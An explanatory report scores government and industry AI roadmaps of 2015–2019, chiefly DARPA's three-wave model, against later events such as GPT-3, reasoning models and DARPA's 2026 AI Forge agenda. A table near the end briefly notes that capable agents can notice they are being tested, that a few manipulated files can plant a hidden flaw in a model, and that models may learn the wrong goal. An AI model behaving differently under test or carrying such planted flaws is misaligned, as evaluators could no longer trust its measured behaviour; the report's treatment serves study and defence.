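# Government and industry AI roadmaps of 2015–2019, scored against what happened

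## What the roadmaps were, and how a roadmap can be scored

An artificial intelligence (AI) roadmap is a published document that sets out future stages, targets or priorities for AI. Defence agencies, governments, consulting firms and AI laboratories published dozens of them between 2015 and 2019. Some included dates and sums of money, while others set out only a sequence in which one kind of AI would replace another. Almost all of them appeared before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, became useful to ordinary people, so they are a good record of what informed people expected of AI shortly before it changed course.

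The documents take several forms. Wave models divide AI into successive kinds of technology, each overcoming the limits of the one before. The best known came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. National strategies, such as China's and Japan's from 2017, set targets and assign ministries and budgets to them. Consulting firms such as McKinsey, PwC and Gartner published estimates of how many jobs AI would change, how much it would add to economic growth and how long particular technologies would take to mature. Researchers also wrote roadmaps, at Facebook and OpenAI and, in 2019, for the US research community as a whole. These are mostly lists of problems to solve. Reports by government advisers, such as JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government on defence, fall somewhere between these forms.

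The timing of the roadmaps owes a lot to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples. In 2012 a University of Toronto network won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Speech recognition and translation improved in the following years, and in March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, years earlier than many specialists had expected. Officials and executives had to decide how much to spend on AI and on which parts of it, and a roadmap was a natural way to argue for their choices.

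Those successes also shaped what the writers considered normal. Each system was narrow AI, built for one task. Most learned from labelled data, training examples that people had marked with the right answer, and labelling was slow and expensive. Most writers saw general AI, a system able to do the full range of human cognitive tasks, as separate and distant.

### What happened between 2017 and 2026

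In June 2017 a team made up mostly of Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that weighs all the words in a passage against each other at once, whereas earlier designs read them in sequence. The team meant it for translation, but because its computation splits easily across many chips, engineers could also use far more data and hardware to train a single model.

OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, used the transformer for a series of large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that people can then use for many tasks. The costly step is pretraining, in which the network learns from a large body of unlabelled text before it is given a specific task. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It wrote passable paragraphs and produced weak summaries and translations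 without being trained to do either. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. It could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI was confident in larger models because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as model size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) all grow.

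OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. It ran on a successor of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on conversations written by people and on people's ratings of the model's answers.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that progress on several measures of ability clearly sped up from about that time. It added that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, because this kind of training suits programming and mathematics but does not suit much other work.

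Agents came next. These are models that use tools and take many steps on their own to finish a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines a 50% time horizon of five hours to mean that an agent should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. In January 2026, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of roughly five hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about twelve hours. Its margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart.

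Three events from November 2026 mark where the record now stands:

- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's model, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and on the following day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) carried a joint certification that both statement and proof are correct.
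- The same day METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The length of task that models can finish was still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
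- On 5 November METR had reported on how far AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic. Progress on Anthropic's benchmark measure had run 1.9 times faster since October 2025, in the account of EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and METR thought AI probably explained much of the gain without having decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

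### Forecasts, goals and agendas

Anyone scoring a roadmap first has to sort its statements into forecasts, goals and research agendas. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "Driverless lorries will carry a tenth of the country's freight by 2025." A goal is a target that someone means to reach, such as "We shall lead the world in AI by 2030." An agenda is a list of research to fund, and might include "The ministry should fund research on common sense."

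A failed forecast counts against the forecaster's understanding. A goal may fail only because the money ran out, or succeed because of the money, so it is fair to record whether its owners met it. An agenda contains no predictions, so a scorer can only test the reasons given for it. For example, if the case for funding common-sense research is that no system will converse sensibly without it, that claim is a forecast and can be scored as one.

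The verb in a sentence doesn't reliably show whether the sentence is a forecast or a goal. Governments often write "will" when they are making a commitment, and companies write "could" about things they plainly expect. The reader has to judge from context, and when the context is unclear, it is safer to treat the sentence as a goal.

### Five questions and six verdicts

Checking only whether forecasts came true is too coarse a way to score a roadmap. A roadmap might give the right year for machines to hold conversations but be wrong about how this would be achieved and who would pay for it, and a government that followed its advice would have spent its money badly. The scoring therefore uses five questions.

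1. Date: did the thing arrive when the writers expected it?
2. Order of abilities: did abilities arrive in the sequence they expected?
3. Technical route: did the method they expected produce the result?
4. Breadth: were the systems as narrow, or as general, as they expected?
5. Builders: did the kind of organisation they expected do the building?

Few roadmaps offer an answer to all five. Where one is silent, it gets no verdict.

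A claim is right if events matched it. It is too early if the predicted event happened after the predicted date, and too late if the event happened well before it. These two labels apply only to dates. A claim is wrong if its date has passed and the event has not happened, or if something else happened instead. It is not yet due if its date is still ahead, even if the evidence already favors one outcome. For example, a target for 2030 is not yet due in December 2026 unless it has already been met. A claim is not scorable if two fair readers could disagree about whether the event happened, or if no public record could settle the question.

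A forecast that conversation would arrive "by 2030" is literally true if it arrived in 2022, but it should be scored as too late if the roadmap put conversation in the last stage of a fifteen-year plan, after several easier things. A writer who did that plainly did not expect it in the first half.

### Why nobody can compute a probability score

Forecasting tournaments use a stricter tool, the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability p. Afterwards the scorer sets o to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences over all N events:

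Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The roadmaps contain almost no probabilities, so the formula has no p. A scorer could read every unqualified "will" as 100%, but the score would then just be the share of claims that failed, and a writer who thought a claim 60% likely would be scored the same as one who was certain. Luke Muehlhauser explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for a forecaster who gave each of them 50%, but a poor one for a forecaster who gave each 90%. Muehlhauser, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had hoped to learn from old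 long-range forecasts how far to trust new ones, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Besides the missing probabilities, he found vague wording, weak incentives to be accurate, and few simple baselines, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether a forecast had been hard to make.

More recent forecasts have been precise enough to score. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, whose results Epoch AI analysed, 421 people answered precise questions, including three on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of those medians is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are far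 too few to judge skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, was also carefully worded but could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Cotra also gave an explicit forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

### Earlier attempts to grade technology forecasts

The closest precedent for grading a set of official-looking forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Their five sources were an Army project, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by Ralph Peters, who was then an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81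 statements from these sources, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments in total. A statement counted as entirely true if a working system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Partly true statements received partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

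The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information (sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, command and control) averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap too large to attribute to chance. An older study by Richard Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with under 50% of the rest. Albright attributed this to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had, which forecasters could extend.

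These figures look encouraging, but they are hard to reconcile with another study that Kott and Perconti cite. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of eleven years or more succeeded. Much of the gap may come from the scoring rules. Fye's team required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, which for a 1991 forecast about 2020 means roughly 2011 to 2029. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so a device that appeared in 1995 would have counted in full. They also removed caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into an unqualified prediction. Muehlhauser lists their study among those with many of the faults he describes.

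The more serious gap for AI is one that Kott and Perconti acknowledge. They graded the forecasters' predictions but did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. They call such a miss just as serious as a false prediction. Under their method, a 2016 roadmap that made ten modest, accurate claims about image recognition and never mentioned language models would earn full marks. The questions about route and breadth are partly meant to catch such omissions.

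### Hindsight and famous quotations

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to think it was easier to foresee than it was. It makes vague old forecasts look accurate and reasonable guesses that failed look foolish. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that the year 2000 would have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would satisfy that, or a program that can only pass IQ tests.

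Selective examples do as much damage, because people quote the hits or the failures depending on whether they think forecasting works. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see what AI researchers had predicted since the 1950s. He agreed that there was real over-optimism from 1956 to 1973, but found that some of the best-known evidence for it was poor. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. The magazine *Life* reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

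Less quotable evidence suggests that early expectations were more moderate. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The published predictions are also not a representative sample. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 and found that about 70% came from three small groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011–2012. He was impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, but admitted that he would never know how it read to someone who had not seen the next fifty years.

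One way to avoid cherry-picking is to choose forecasters by a rule unrelated to whether they were right. Dan Luu, for instance, took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The equivalent for roadmaps is to score whole documents, not just their best or worst lines, and to decide what each sentence meant in the year it was written before looking up what happened.

### A worked example

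Suppose a 2016 government report had contained this invented sentence: "Around 2030, our national laboratories will complete a customer-service system that learns from millions of labelled conversations and can talk naturally about its subject; systems that write software will come later."

The forecast of systems that talk naturally, dated 2030, can already be scored as about eight years too late, because ChatGPT brought such systems to the public in November 2022. The forecast also wrongly put natural conversation before code-writing. GitHub released Copilot, a code-writing assistant built on an OpenAI language model, in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

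The sentence is also wrong about the route, though less clearly. People did write and rate conversations for ChatGPT, but as a finishing step, and most of what the model could do came from pretraining on unlabelled text. The sentence is completely wrong about breadth, since the system that arrived could talk about nearly any subject and also wrote the software. It is also wrong about who would build the system, which came from a private company.

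A scorer who checked only whether machines would be holding natural conversations by 2030 would have marked the sentence correct, but a ministry that acted on it would have spent years paying people to label customer-service calls. If the sentence had begun with "We aim to" instead of making a prediction, its first clause would be a goal for 2030, and in December 2026 the laboratories would still have time to meet it.

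## DARPA's three waves of AI

The best known of the roadmaps, and one of the shortest, is *Powerful But Limited*, a 2016 slide presentation by Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director. She defined intelligence as an ability to process information and divided it into four parts: perceiving, learning, abstracting (creating new meanings) and reasoning (planning and deciding). She then sorted AI technology into three waves by how much of each part it had.

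Prabhakar called the first wave handcrafted knowledge. Engineers write rules for a well-defined domain and the computer reasons over them, as tax software does with the tax code. Such systems cannot learn, and they handle uncertainty badly. In the second wave, statistical learning, engineers build a statistical model for a specific kind of problem and train it on large amounts of data. Her examples included image recognition, Apple's Siri and AlphaGo. She said these systems could make fine-grained classifications and predictions but had "no contextual capability and minimal reasoning ability". The third wave, contextual adaptation, was still to come. Its systems would build explanatory models of real-world phenomena, learn and reason as they encountered new tasks, and communicate naturally with people.

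DARPA kept the scheme for years. Its deputy director, Highnam (2018), summarised the waves with the verbs describe, recognise and explain. He dated the first to the 1960s–1980s and the second from the 1990s onwards, and marked the third only as "emerging". The presentations give no more specific date for the third wave, so this report does not score the wave model on timing.

John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, presented the full argument in a 2017 talk, which Technica Curiosa published in prose as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He rated each wave on the four abilities, roughly as follows.

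| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Poor | None | None | Strong, on narrow problems |
| Statistical learning | Strong | Strong | None | Minimal |
| Contextual adaptation (expected) | Strong, through a model of the world | From a few examples | Some | Strong, using the same model |

Launchbury illustrated the shift from one wave to the next with DARPA's desert race for driverless cars. In 2004 no car finished the course of about 140 miles, and none got further than eight miles. The cars could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five finished, because the teams had switched to methods that learned the terrain from sensor data and worked with probabilities.

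### Launchbury's argument for a third wave

Launchbury began by explaining neural networks geometrically. A photograph with a thousand pixels is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Photographs of one person's face clump together on a thin curved surface in that space, called a manifold. Photographs of someone else form another surface, and the two may wind around each other like the arms of a spiral. To tell the two people apart, a neural network has to untangle the surfaces.

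Launchbury described neural networks as "spreadsheets on steroids". Each layer of a network does part of the untangling. A layer takes a list of numbers x and returns σ(Wx + b). The matrix W stretches and rotates the space, b shifts it, and the function σ squashes it. After perhaps twenty layers, the surfaces are far enough apart for a simple boundary to separate them. Engineers start with random values for W and b. They feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer and adjust the values to bring the output closer, repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

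This gives the network a boundary that worked on its training examples but does not teach it what a face is. Launchbury showed the consequences with three failures.

- An image-captioning system, which Prabhakar's slides credit to Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li, could correctly describe a construction worker in an orange vest. It also captioned another picture "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which Launchbury thought no human being would ever say. He concluded that such systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".
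- An engineer worked backwards through a vision network's calculations to design a faint distortion, then added it to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any difference, but the network classified the new picture as a gibbon with 99% certainty.
- Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Many of them deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours.

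Launchbury's last complaint was that a network needs 50,000 to 100,000 examples to learn to read handwriting well, while a child may need one or two. He pointed to a different kind of program that can learn from one or two examples. It has a model of how the hand moves to form each character. Given an unfamiliar squiggle, it compares the squiggle with what its models of, for example, a four and a nine would produce, and picks the closer match.

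He expected the third wave to consist of systems like this one, except that they would build their own models over time. They would use the models to perceive, reason and make decisions, and could also use them to explain those decisions. For example, a third-wave system would explain the label "cat" by pointing to the ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave classifier can only report that "cat" had the highest probability.

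The argument is weakest in the step from the failures to the remedy. The failures showed that the networks of 2017 were unreliable and easy to fool, but not that the same kind of network, trained on different data or far more of it, would still be unable to reason or adapt. The handwriting comparison has a similar problem. A child who learns a numeral from two examples has already spent years looking at things and holding pencils, while the network in Launchbury's example starts from random numbers. A fairer comparison would use a network that had already learned a lot about other things, which few people had tried at scale by 2017.

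### The AI Next campaign

On 7 September 2018 Prabhakar's successor, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years that covered both existing and new programmes. DARPA's whole budget request for 2019 was $3.4 billion, according to Highnam's slides.

DARPA (2018) argued for looking beyond second-wave methods because they need a lot of good training data, handle changing conditions poorly, offer few performance guarantees and cannot explain their results. Walker added that training for such machines "must cover every eventuality", which he considered both expensive and impossible.

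The page for DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* lists five areas of work:

- new capabilities for the Defense Department, such as automating the approval of software before it goes into use
- more robust systems, whose ways of failing engineers understand
- defences against people who try to fool a system or corrupt its data
- more efficient hardware, and learning methods that need much less labelled data
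- a next generation of algorithms that can explain their actions and reason with common sense

Two DARPA programmes, Explainable AI and Machine Common Sense, set testable aims for the last area. DARPA also promised quick grants for risky ideas, with work starting within three months of a call for proposals and feasibility determined within 18 months of the award.

Most of AI Next is an agenda, so little of it can be scored. It had a few concrete targets, such as vetting a security clearance in a week and approving a software system in a day, and Highnam's slides added designing chips ten times faster with fewer people. None had a target year. DARPA has since marked the campaign complete, but the campaign page gives no results for these targets, so they cannot be scored either.

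The reasons for the agenda are easier to score because they were claims about the limits of second-wave methods. The campaign page called collecting, labelling and vetting training data "prohibitively costly and time-consuming". Launchbury had gone further and predicted that the first two waves "by themselves are not going to be sufficient". Less than two years after Walker's announcement, OpenAI ran an experiment that tested these claims.

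### GPT-3 and the claim of "no contextual capability"

GPT-3 was trained by the second-wave method that Launchbury had described. Its engineers started with random weights, fed in data, compared each output with the right answer and adjusted the weights. But the right answer was always the next word of the text, so nobody had to label the data.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Each model processed 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. The team then froze the parameters, so anything a model learned about a new task had to come from the prompt. The prompt contained an instruction only, an instruction and one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

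At the time, researchers usually trained a model further on thousands of labelled examples of each task. The table compares GPT-3, given only examples in its prompt, with models that had been trained this way or held the previous record.

| Test | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions, answered from memory | 71.2% | 60.5% for a trained model also answering from memory; 68.0% for a trained model that could search 21 million documents |
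| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0%, the previous record |
| SuperGLUE: average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 for BERT-Large, a trained Google model; 89.0 for the best trained model |
| WiC, one of the eight: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4% | 50% for guessing; 76.1% for the best trained model |

Other tests measure adaptation more directly, because the team designed them to be unlike anything in the training text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a version with random punctuation and spaces between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. The team also defined an invented verb, "screeg", as swinging a sword at something, and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes and then we went outside", which is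 a little awkward but has the right ending on the verb.

GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a tenth of five-digit additions. Memorisation does not explain this, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17. Many wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, a mistake people make when working out a sum. Accuracy depended heavily on model size, and the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right.

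Brown and colleagues could not say how much GPT-3 was learning tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks from its training. They thought the invented tasks were probably new to it, but translation clearly was not. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, although removing the suspect questions changed most scores very little. GPT-3 did no better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

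Even on the least generous reading, the experiments contradict the claim that second-wave methods have no contextual capability. Prabhakar's phrase fairly described the systems on her slide, each of which did the job its engineers had built it for, but it was wrong about the method. Her definition of the second wave, with its models "for specific problem domains", was also wrong about breadth, since one model now did trivia, arithmetic and translation. Walker's point about covering every eventuality fails for a similar reason, because training on a very wide range of text let the model handle many cases that its training had not covered.

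DARPA was right that labelling data was expensive but wrong that second-wave methods could not avoid it. Launchbury's comparison with a child still has some force, however, because GPT-3 needed little additional data to learn a new task only after it had been trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged.

The wave model was still in use the year GPT-3 came out. *DARPA's Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (Fouse, Cross and Lapin, 2020) introduced six articles on the three waves in *AI Magazine* that year.

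### Reasoning

The other half of Prabhakar's phrase, "minimal reasoning ability", stayed accurate for longer. GPT-3's trouble with five-digit sums and questions about melting cheese fits it well. Brown and colleagues expected scaling up prediction alone to run into limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images. Developers later added all three.

Reasoning models came out of the reinforcement learning. One measure of their early progress is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. Scientific American reported that in 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution. A version that used several agents at once reached 44.4%. Those scores are now out of date. In November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis,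 and the Lean community blog published the certification that the proof is correct.

"Minimal reasoning ability" is therefore wrong too, though METR staff found in the same month that models were still poor at work that requires judgment and can't be checked quickly.

DARPA also had the order of abilities wrong. It expected that systems would first learn to build explanatory models, which would then let them communicate fluently and adapt to new tasks, but systems learned to do both without building such models.

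### What DARPA got right

The three failures Launchbury identified have held up much better than his conclusion. AI systems are so often unreliable on single cases that METR's best-known measure of agents is the length of task at which they succeed half the time. Brown and colleagues had noticed the same unreliability in GPT-3, whose performance on standard tests varied much more than people's did.

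Adversarial inputs have also remained a problem. Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that Launchbury once ran, discussed them in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. A sticker on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign, and a well-designed patch can make the system classify a tank as a school bus. DARPA had funded defences against such attacks and given them to the Defense Department, but Turek did not present the problem as solved.

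The third fault was opacity. Turek said that a large language model can give a compelling answer without anyone being able to establish why. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, added that the model will supply an explanation if asked, but that it often has nothing to do with the real cause. This weakens Launchbury's cat example. A chatbot can now produce the explanation he wanted, that the animal in the photograph has ears, paws and fur, but this may not reflect how it reached its answer.

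DARPA deserves credit for these diagnoses, which were easy to make about the systems of 2017 but remain true of far more capable ones. DARPA was wrong to infer that a technology with these faults could not also reason, converse or adapt.

### Has the third wave arrived?

A defender of the wave model can argue that today's systems are the third wave. Launchbury said the first two waves had to come together, and the most capable systems now combine neural networks with older, rule-based software. JASON's scientists also saw promise in such hybrids.

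In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, owes its quality to a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic) rather than to scaling. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that AI needs this combination. A leak of Claude Code's source code revealed a central component of 3,167 lines, much of it a single set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus regards this as classical symbolic AI, and says the same of any model that runs code to get an answer.

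Tools raised Grok 4's exam score by about half. DARPA saw the same potential in its competition to find and fix software flaws automatically, where Turek thought a compelling entry might combine language models with symbolic programs that analyse code. But Marcus does not compare Claude Code's rules with a strong model to the same rules with a weak one, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the quality comes from the rules. GPT-3 learned to remove punctuation from words without any tools.

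DARPA's own definitions are a bigger problem for this defence. AlphaGo used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a symbolic search to explore them, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), reprinted from *Nature*, treats it as a hybrid system. Prabhakar put AlphaGo in the second wave. If a neural network combined with search was second wave in 2016, it cannot be third wave now just because it performs much better.

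The third-wave definition had three parts, and current systems satisfy them unevenly:

- **Natural communication with people.** Chatbots clearly meet this.
- **Learning and reasoning on new tasks.** Language models largely meet this within a single conversation or task. They do not normally go on learning from what happens to them afterwards.
- **Explanatory models of real-world phenomena.** Nobody has shown that they meet this. Researchers who trust in scaling contend that a network cannot predict text really well without building a model of the world inside itself. Turek called this a hypothesis, and was sceptical that current methods would guarantee a model good enough for human-level intelligence.

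Proof checkers come closest to the third part, because a proof in Lean includes every step. But Prabhakar asked for explanations of the real world, and a Lean proof explains why a theorem is true. It also doesn't show how the model came up with the proof.

The other defence is that the third wave is still to come. Vincent Carchidi, a defence analyst, argues this in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). He places language models in the second wave because they learn statistical associations from ever larger datasets. As evidence that DARPA agrees, he cites its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, which tests whether deeply integrating neural and symbolic methods would make systems generalise better to new situations and give people grounds for trusting them. Carchidi argues that DARPA would not need ANSR if neural networks had already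 secured AI's future as a partner in defence.

DARPA did see a gap in existing methods. In its call for ANSR proposals, DARPA (2022) said that learning from data alone lacked transparency and robustness and had "unsustainable computational and data needs". Symbolic methods could offer assurance but coped badly with real-world uncertainty. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), which announced the winning teams, the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". The programme was small, though, as the budget figures that Carchidi cites add up to about $47 million over four years. They fall from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026, which he attributes to reorganisation and the programme's likely near-completion. DARPA's decision to fund the research shows that it considered the question open, but is little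 evidence for any particular answer.

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks need symbolic methods added to them. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority thought that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts was "probably a mistake", because general methods with more computing power had repeatedly beaten them since the 1950s. The best evidence for Launchbury's side is that symbolic reasoning can reduce the amount of data a system needs. In work by Jiayuan Mao, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other with 99% accuracy. With symbolic reasoning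 added, a tenth as many examples were enough, and 1% as many still gave 92% accuracy. That is a large saving on a narrow task, similar to that of the handwriting program Launchbury admired.

The third wave may still come, but that prediction is much weaker than the one DARPA made. Launchbury thought that machines would need explanatory models to reason and adapt, and the wave model was wrong about that. The remaining claim is that machines need explanatory models for people to understand and trust them, and it has no date. If the third wave means whatever finally fixes the faults of current systems, no evidence could count against it.

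### What DARPA says is missing in 2026

In August 2026, DARPA's Matthew Marge briefed a conference of dialogue researchers on a new programme called AI Forge (*Frontier AI for National Security*, 2026). His slides do not mention waves. One charts the computing power behind well-known systems, including GPT-3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, under the heading "Amazing progress in ML fueled by compute power (and data)". Four years earlier, DARPA had called machine learning's need for computing power and data unsustainable.

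Marge argues that AI Forge is needed because companies build for speed and usefulness, while national security needs systems that people can verify and trust under attack. He thinks the market will not close this gap by itself. DARPA's report *AI Forge* (June 2026) sets out 15 research problems in understanding what models do, controlling them, and defending them against attack. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January. Comparing the list with what DARPA said in 2018 shows which of its complaints remain.

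| DARPA's complaint in 2018 | DARPA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems cannot explain their results | Still a complaint. Many methods for interpreting models find only correlations, and operators need causes |
| They come with few performance guarantees | Still a complaint. Benchmarks do not reliably predict performance in the field, and capable agents can notice that they are in a test |
| People can fool them or corrupt their data | Still a complaint, and wider. A small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a hidden flaw in a model that learns from a huge dataset |
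| They do not adapt to changing conditions | Partly a complaint. Periodic retraining is often too slow, and a system that learns continuously gives attackers a way in |
| They lack contextual reasoning | Much narrower. A model may still fail badly in a new situation because it learned the wrong goal |
| Labelled data costs too much | Absent from the 15 problems |

The fourth row describes the problem Tay had, but with enemies instead of internet trolls. DARPA has decided that the benefits of continuous learning outweigh the risks, and wants researchers to find ways to distinguish real changes in the world from deliberate attempts to mislead the system.

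One of the problems, which would have looked odd on a list from 2018, is how to evaluate AI systems that do science. DARPA wants new methods because some models are beginning to surpass human experts and ordinary benchmarks cannot judge their work.

On its AI Next page, DARPA said it was "now creating the next wave of AI technologies". That is best read as a goal, and DARPA did not meet it. Private companies built the large language models, though DARPA could fairly claim some of the groundwork, since Prabhakar's slides listed a DARPA deep learning programme from 2010 and linked it to the later AI laboratories at Facebook and Baidu. Under AI Forge, those companies will supply models and computing power to university teams, who will work in six-month projects on a list of problems that DARPA will revise every six months.

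## Two DARPA programmes with testable aims: Machine Common Sense and Explainable AI

Most of AI Next was a list of research topics, but two DARPA programmes turned the promises of the third wave into measurable aims. Machine Common Sense was part of the campaign, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018), and set percentage targets for machines in each of its four years. Explainable AI began in May 2017, more than a year before the campaign, and tested whether a machine's explanations helped the people who used it.

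### What DARPA expected of Machine Common Sense

DARPA used "common sense" to mean the background knowledge that nearly everyone shares about how objects behave and why people do things, along with the facts an average adult knows. It lets a person see at once whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, and that "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" is not about a flying canyon. People seldom write this knowledge down because it is so obvious. Earlier researchers had tried to enter it by hand, most famously in Cyc, a project that had been running for decades. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research nonprofit, called common sense "the dark matter of artificial intelligence" in MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense*.

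DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), on 19 October 2018. It argued that machines without common sense could not communicate naturally, behave reasonably in unforeseen situations or learn from new experiences. It thought this was perhaps the biggest barrier between narrow AI and something more general. The programme would run for four years from June 2019, in two strands:

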